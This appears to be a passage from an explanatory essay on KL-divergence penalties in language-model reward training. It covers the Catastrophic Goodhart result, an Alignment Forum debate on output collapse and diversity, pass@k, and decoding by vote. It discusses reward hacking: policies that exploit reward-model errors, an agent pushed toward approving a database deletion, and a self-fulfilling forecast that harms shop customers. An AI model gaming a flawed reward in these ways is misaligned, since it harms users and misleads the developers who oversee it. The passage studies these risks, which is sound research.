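A policy can also fail while keeping almost all of its variety. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the measured reward as true quality plus an error. It proves that if very large errors are common enough, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high measured reward while staying arbitrarily close to the pretrained model and gaining no real quality.

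"Common enough" here means heavy-tailed: the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Suppose one in t² of the pretrained model's outputs has a reward above t because of such errors, so one in a million exceeds 1,000. The argument mixes two policies:

1. The new policy writes exactly as the pretrained model does 99% of the time. The other 1% of the time, it draws from the outputs with rewards above 1,000.
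2. The average reward rises by roughly 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, or more.
3. The divergence is at most 0.01 × log(1,000,000), or about 0.14.
4. Now raise the threshold to one million, and use the extreme outputs only once in 100,000 times. The average reward still rises by at least about 10, but the divergence is at most 0.0003.

In general, using the extreme outputs a fraction c/t of the time adds about c to the average reward and at most (c/t) · log(t²) to the KL divergence, which approaches zero as t grows. Since c can be any number, the penalized objective has no maximum at any β, and the constant Z in the conditioned distribution is infinite. Almost all the policy's outputs are still ordinary, so true quality barely changes unless the rare outputs are extremely good.

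If the share of outputs above t falls as e^(−t), the logarithm is t, so a gain of c requires a divergence of about c, however high t is. The KL penalty can then limit the gain. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed in this sense and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's quality keeps rising as the penalty is weakened. They acknowledge that errors in practice probably aren't independent of quality.

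They also checked whether existing reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with two open reward models, and used one of those models to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, though one case on random tokens was ambiguous. They then searched for adversarial texts with unusually high rewards. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, and the text was so improbable that the divergence would have been about 13.

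The theorem describes a possible failure that the researchers did not observe. They note that only some high-scoring policies are harmful, so the outcome depends on the course of training. The failure can't occur if the reward has an upper limit, as in a pass-or-fail check. But the researchers conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on imperfect learned rewards has worked as well as it has, since how well the penalty protects against failure depends on how the reward's errors are distributed.

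## Is collapse a fault if the remaining output is the best one?

Collapse is harmful when the model settles on garbled text or on output that exploits a flaw in the reward. Korbak and colleagues also object to collapse when the reward is perfect and the one remaining output is the best. Several readers disputed this when the argument appeared on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The disagreement depends on what the model is for and how far its developers can trust the reward.

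### The debate on the Alignment Forum

Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, argued that training should often aim for a policy with zero entropy. In his view, a model should give the output that looks best given its beliefs, and the best action isn't random. Suppose a model is 60% confident that the answer to a question is A and 40% confident that it is B. If it always answers A, it has a 60% chance of being right. If it answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, its chance falls to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%.

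Christiano accepted that randomness can help when people sample a model several times without giving it access to its earlier attempts. But he thought a better reward would remove the need for randomness. If the reward is for solving the problem given that the previous attempts failed, an output is worth less the more it resembles them, so even a deterministic policy would be rewarded for trying something new.

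Christiano therefore saw closeness to web text as a stopgap. He thought a developer who wants ten diverse samples should put diversity into the reward, because there is no particular reason to expect that staying close to web text will provide it. He granted that rewarding diversity is hard in the short run. He saw the KL penalty as useful mainly because it keeps the policy exploring and slows its changes enough for the reward model to stay accurate, and he agreed with Jacob Hilton that other ways of limiting the change would probably work too.

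Another commenter broadly disagreed and wanted the trained model to correspond to a real conditional of the pretrained distribution. This commenter doubted that people will ever give good enough feedback on tasks as complex as telling the truth. If they can't, a policy that optimizes hard for the feedback will exploit errors in that feedback, and staying close to existing data limits the damage. The commenter also argued that the penalty is principled when the goal is to predict the world, because the feedback then only selects part of what the pretrained model already predicts.

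Both arguments have limits. Kwa and colleagues proved that if large reward errors are common enough, a policy can stay very close to the pretrained model and still earn a huge reward without producing better output. A real conditional distribution can also include text that nobody wanted. If honest advice and advice that only appears honest earn the same reward, the conditioned distribution keeps both in their pretrained proportions.

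### A decision-maker or a model of text

Korbak replied to Christiano that web text may already reflect human knowledge, values and rules of reasoning fairly well. Alignment would then consist of learning the distribution of web text and adjusting it a little. The adjustment should be easier than learning good behaviour from scratch, because the reward model needs to be accurate only on text that resembles web text. He added that a Bayesian should keep some prior rather than trust a reward model blindly.

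A third commenter asked how the argument applies when a model acts in an environment, such as by querying a search engine or talking to a person. The model's outputs then affect what it sees next, and the commenter thought developers would want the best policy rather than a faithful distribution over text. Korbak agreed that collapse onto a single best action in each situation is arguably the goal of reinforcement learning. He described the remaining disagreement as mostly philosophical. Closeness to the original distribution may have only instrumental value if the model is a decision-maker and language was only a way to train it, but closeness to human knowledge may be valuable in itself if people consult the model for knowledge and common-sense reasoning.

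The commenter replied that the post had never justified its claim that diversity is good, and that if diversity matters, it should be in the objective. In the commenter's view, the KL penalty began as a trick to make optimization work, and whether people prefer the conditioned distribution to the single best output is an empirical question.

The penalty is also a poor measure of how far an agent's behaviour has changed. The forum post *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base* argues that developers want to limit changes in the distribution over outcomes, while the usual penalty limits changes in the distribution over actions. Suppose an agent has to answer yes or no before deleting a database, and training raises the probability of "yes" from 1% to 50%. The divergence at that step is only about 1.6, compared with about 72 for always writing the same harmless 24-token sentence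 in the earlier example.

According to the post, the way models learn does provide some protection. In its example, a model is asked to get someone's grandmother out of a burning building quickly. The model is unlikely to blow up the building, even if that would earn a high reward, unless similar strategies have worked for it before, but it still could.

### Finding one answer with many samples

In a footnote, Korbak and colleagues concede that a person who asks for a translation or a summary may want only the best one. They still see two benefits in a model that gives a full distribution.

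The distribution can show how uncertain the model is. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers to which it gives a 70% probability are right. Korbak and colleagues cite evidence that larger models are often well calibrated, which makes them safer to use where mistakes could do serious harm. A hospital could send a translated instruction to a human translator when the model's confidence is low. After collapse, the model gives nearly every answer a probability close to 100%, so its confidence no longer distinguishes doubtful answers from safe ones.

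The distribution also helps find a good answer, because the most probable output is often poor. One method, minimum Bayes risk decoding, samples several candidates and picks the one most similar, on average, to what the model might have written. Suppose a translation model has these four candidates. The first three have a similarity of 0.8 to one another and zero to the fourth, "Yes", and every text has a similarity of 1 to itself.

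| Translation | Probability | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| "The meeting is cancelled" | 28% | 0.62 |
| "The meeting was cancelled" | 22% | 0.60 |
| "The meeting has been cancelled" | 20% | 0.60 |
| "Yes" | 30% | 0.30 |

"Yes" is the most probable translation, but the method chooses "The meeting is cancelled" because 70% of the probability is on sentences with roughly that meaning.

Majority voting over final answers, also called self-consistency, does something similar for questions with short answers. Suppose four different solutions, each with a probability of 15%, lead to the correct answer, 12, while one solution with a probability of 25% leads to the wrong answer, 15. The wrong solution is the most probable one, but 12 wins the vote with 60%. Voting fails when the model's most common answer is wrong, and it adds nothing once every sample is the same.

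Both methods end with one output, so Christiano could accept them. They use variety as a step toward the best answer, and a developer could in principle train a policy to give the winning answer directly. The footnote therefore gives a good reason not to collapse the model too early, but it doesn't show that users should receive varied answers.

### A math problem and repeated attempts

The two sides have little to disagree about when the model can already solve a math problem. A student who reads one correct solution is served equally well whether the model always writes that solution or varies among correct ones. Bad feedback is also less of a worry when a program checks the answer. In lecture slides on reward training, Lambert describes a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model's training run with β at zero as healthy. Over about a million episodes, the model's reward climbed, while its divergence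 from the starting model rose and then fluctuated.

Harder problems give variety more value. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 96% chance of solving it within 64 attempts. Suppose model A has this 5% chance on each of two problems, while model B always solves one and never solves the other. With one attempt per problem, B solves 50% of the problems on average and A solves 5%. With 64 attempts, B still solves 50%, but A solves 96%.

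A model with a record of its failed attempts can do even better than one that chooses randomly, so this doesn't settle the argument in favour of randomness. Suppose exactly one of two approaches to a problem works, and the model assigns a 60% probability to the first.

| How the model chooses | One attempt | Two attempts | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first approach | 60% | 60% | 60% |
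| At random, 60% first and 40% second | 52% | 76% | 99.8% |
| First approach, then the other | 60% | 100% | 100% |

The last policy is deterministic, as Christiano recommends, and does at least as well as random choice in every case. It requires a record of which approach it tried before. Copies that run in parallel don't have access to one another's work, but a developer could number them and train each number to take a different approach. Standard training instead rewards each attempt on its own, so it favours the policy in the top row.

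Experimental results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed. Kruszewski and colleagues' Lean prover, trained without a penalty, solved more problems than the original model in a single attempt but fewer in 256, so a user who could run 256 attempts would have done better with the original. Jin and colleagues' math model improved on both single and repeated attempts, and Lochab and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model improved on repeated attempts with almost no loss of single-attempt accuracy, so more variety doesn't always mean lower accuracy.

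Pass@k is good evidence for the value of variety only if something can recognize the successful attempt. Lean can, because it checks the entire proof. On the AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, 64 random guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time, but someone without the answer key couldn't tell which guess was right. For that person, majority-vote accuracy matters more than pass@k.

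### A request for a story

Someone who asks for a single bedtime story can't tell whether the model would have written the same one for everybody. If the story is the best available for that reader, collapse hasn't harmed them. It becomes a problem when a parent asks every night, or when a million people ask and all get the same plot, because the value of each story then depends on the others. A reward that scores stories separately doesn't account for this dependence.

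Christiano's proposal is to reward the variety directly. Suppose there are two plots, with quality scores of 0.9 and 0.8, and training scores stories in pairs. Each pair earns the average quality of its two stories, plus 0.5 if their plots differ. If the policy writes the better plot with probability p, its expected reward is

0.8 + 0.1p + 0.5 · 2p(1 − p)

This is highest at p = 0.55, where the policy writes the better plot slightly more often and still writes the other, with no reference to web text. The designer can also choose how much variety to ask for. A KL penalty offers less control because it pulls the policy toward whatever mix of plots the pretrained model has. If 95% of that model's bedtime stories are about a lost rabbit and all its stories earn the same reward, the conditioned distribution is still 95% lost-rabbit stories. Raising the reward of good but rare outputs can correct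 this, but then the prior no longer determines the mix.

The second commenter's worry about feedback applies more strongly to stories than to math. No program can check whether a story is good, and a learned reward may give high scores to strings of praise or stock phrases. If the quality score is unreliable, the bonus for difference makes this worse, because two random strings of words differ more than two good stories do. Christiano's ideal requires a better reward than this. A developer without one can still use the pretrained model as a guide to what a story looks like, even if it is a poor guide to how many rabbits there should be.

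### A forecast

Another commenter on the forum contrasted the weather with a maze. In a maze, knowing the shortest path is better than spreading probability over several good ones. The weather is too chaotic for a limited model to predict exactly, so a forecaster should give probabilities. Whether collapse destroys those probabilities depends on where the model expresses them.

Suppose the chance of rain tomorrow is 70%, and the model must answer "rain" or "no rain" and gets a reward of 1 for being right. Always answering "rain" earns 0.7 on average, while answering "rain" 70% of the time earns 0.58. Training on reward alone therefore favours always answering "rain", and anyone who estimates the chance of rain from repeated samples will get 100%. With a KL penalty, the estimate is still too high. If the pretrained model says "rain" 70% of the time, the optimal policy says it 99% of the time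 with a penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, and 78% of the time with β = 1.

Suppose the model instead writes a percentage, and its penalty is the squared difference between its forecast and the outcome, with rain counted as 1 and no rain as 0. If the chance of rain is 70%, a forecast of 70% has an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21, the lowest of any forecast. A policy that chooses at random between 60% and 80% has an average penalty of 0.22. The best policy always writes "70%", so it has zero entropy and is perfectly calibrated. Christiano's rule works here because the uncertainty is in the text.

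The conditional view also works if the reward is for something other than being right. Suppose the pretrained model imitates careful and careless forecasters, and the careful ones predict rain 70% of the time. A pass-or-fail reward for careful writing removes the careless forecasts and leaves the 70% rate unchanged. The model is then only as good as the forecasters it imitates, whereas a reward based on actual weather could make it better than any of them.

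A forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a shop has a 50% chance of running out of flour, but publishing a forecast of 95% would start a rush that raises the chance to 95%. A 50% forecast that doesn't change behaviour has an average penalty of 0.25, while the 95% forecast has a penalty of about 0.05. Pure reward maximization therefore favours the forecast that makes a shortage more likely. Even with a KL penalty at β = 0.1, the difference in reward multiplies the probability of the 95% forecast relative to the 50% one by about 7.6. The 95% forecast is the best output by the training reward, but the shop's customers would be better off with the 50% one.
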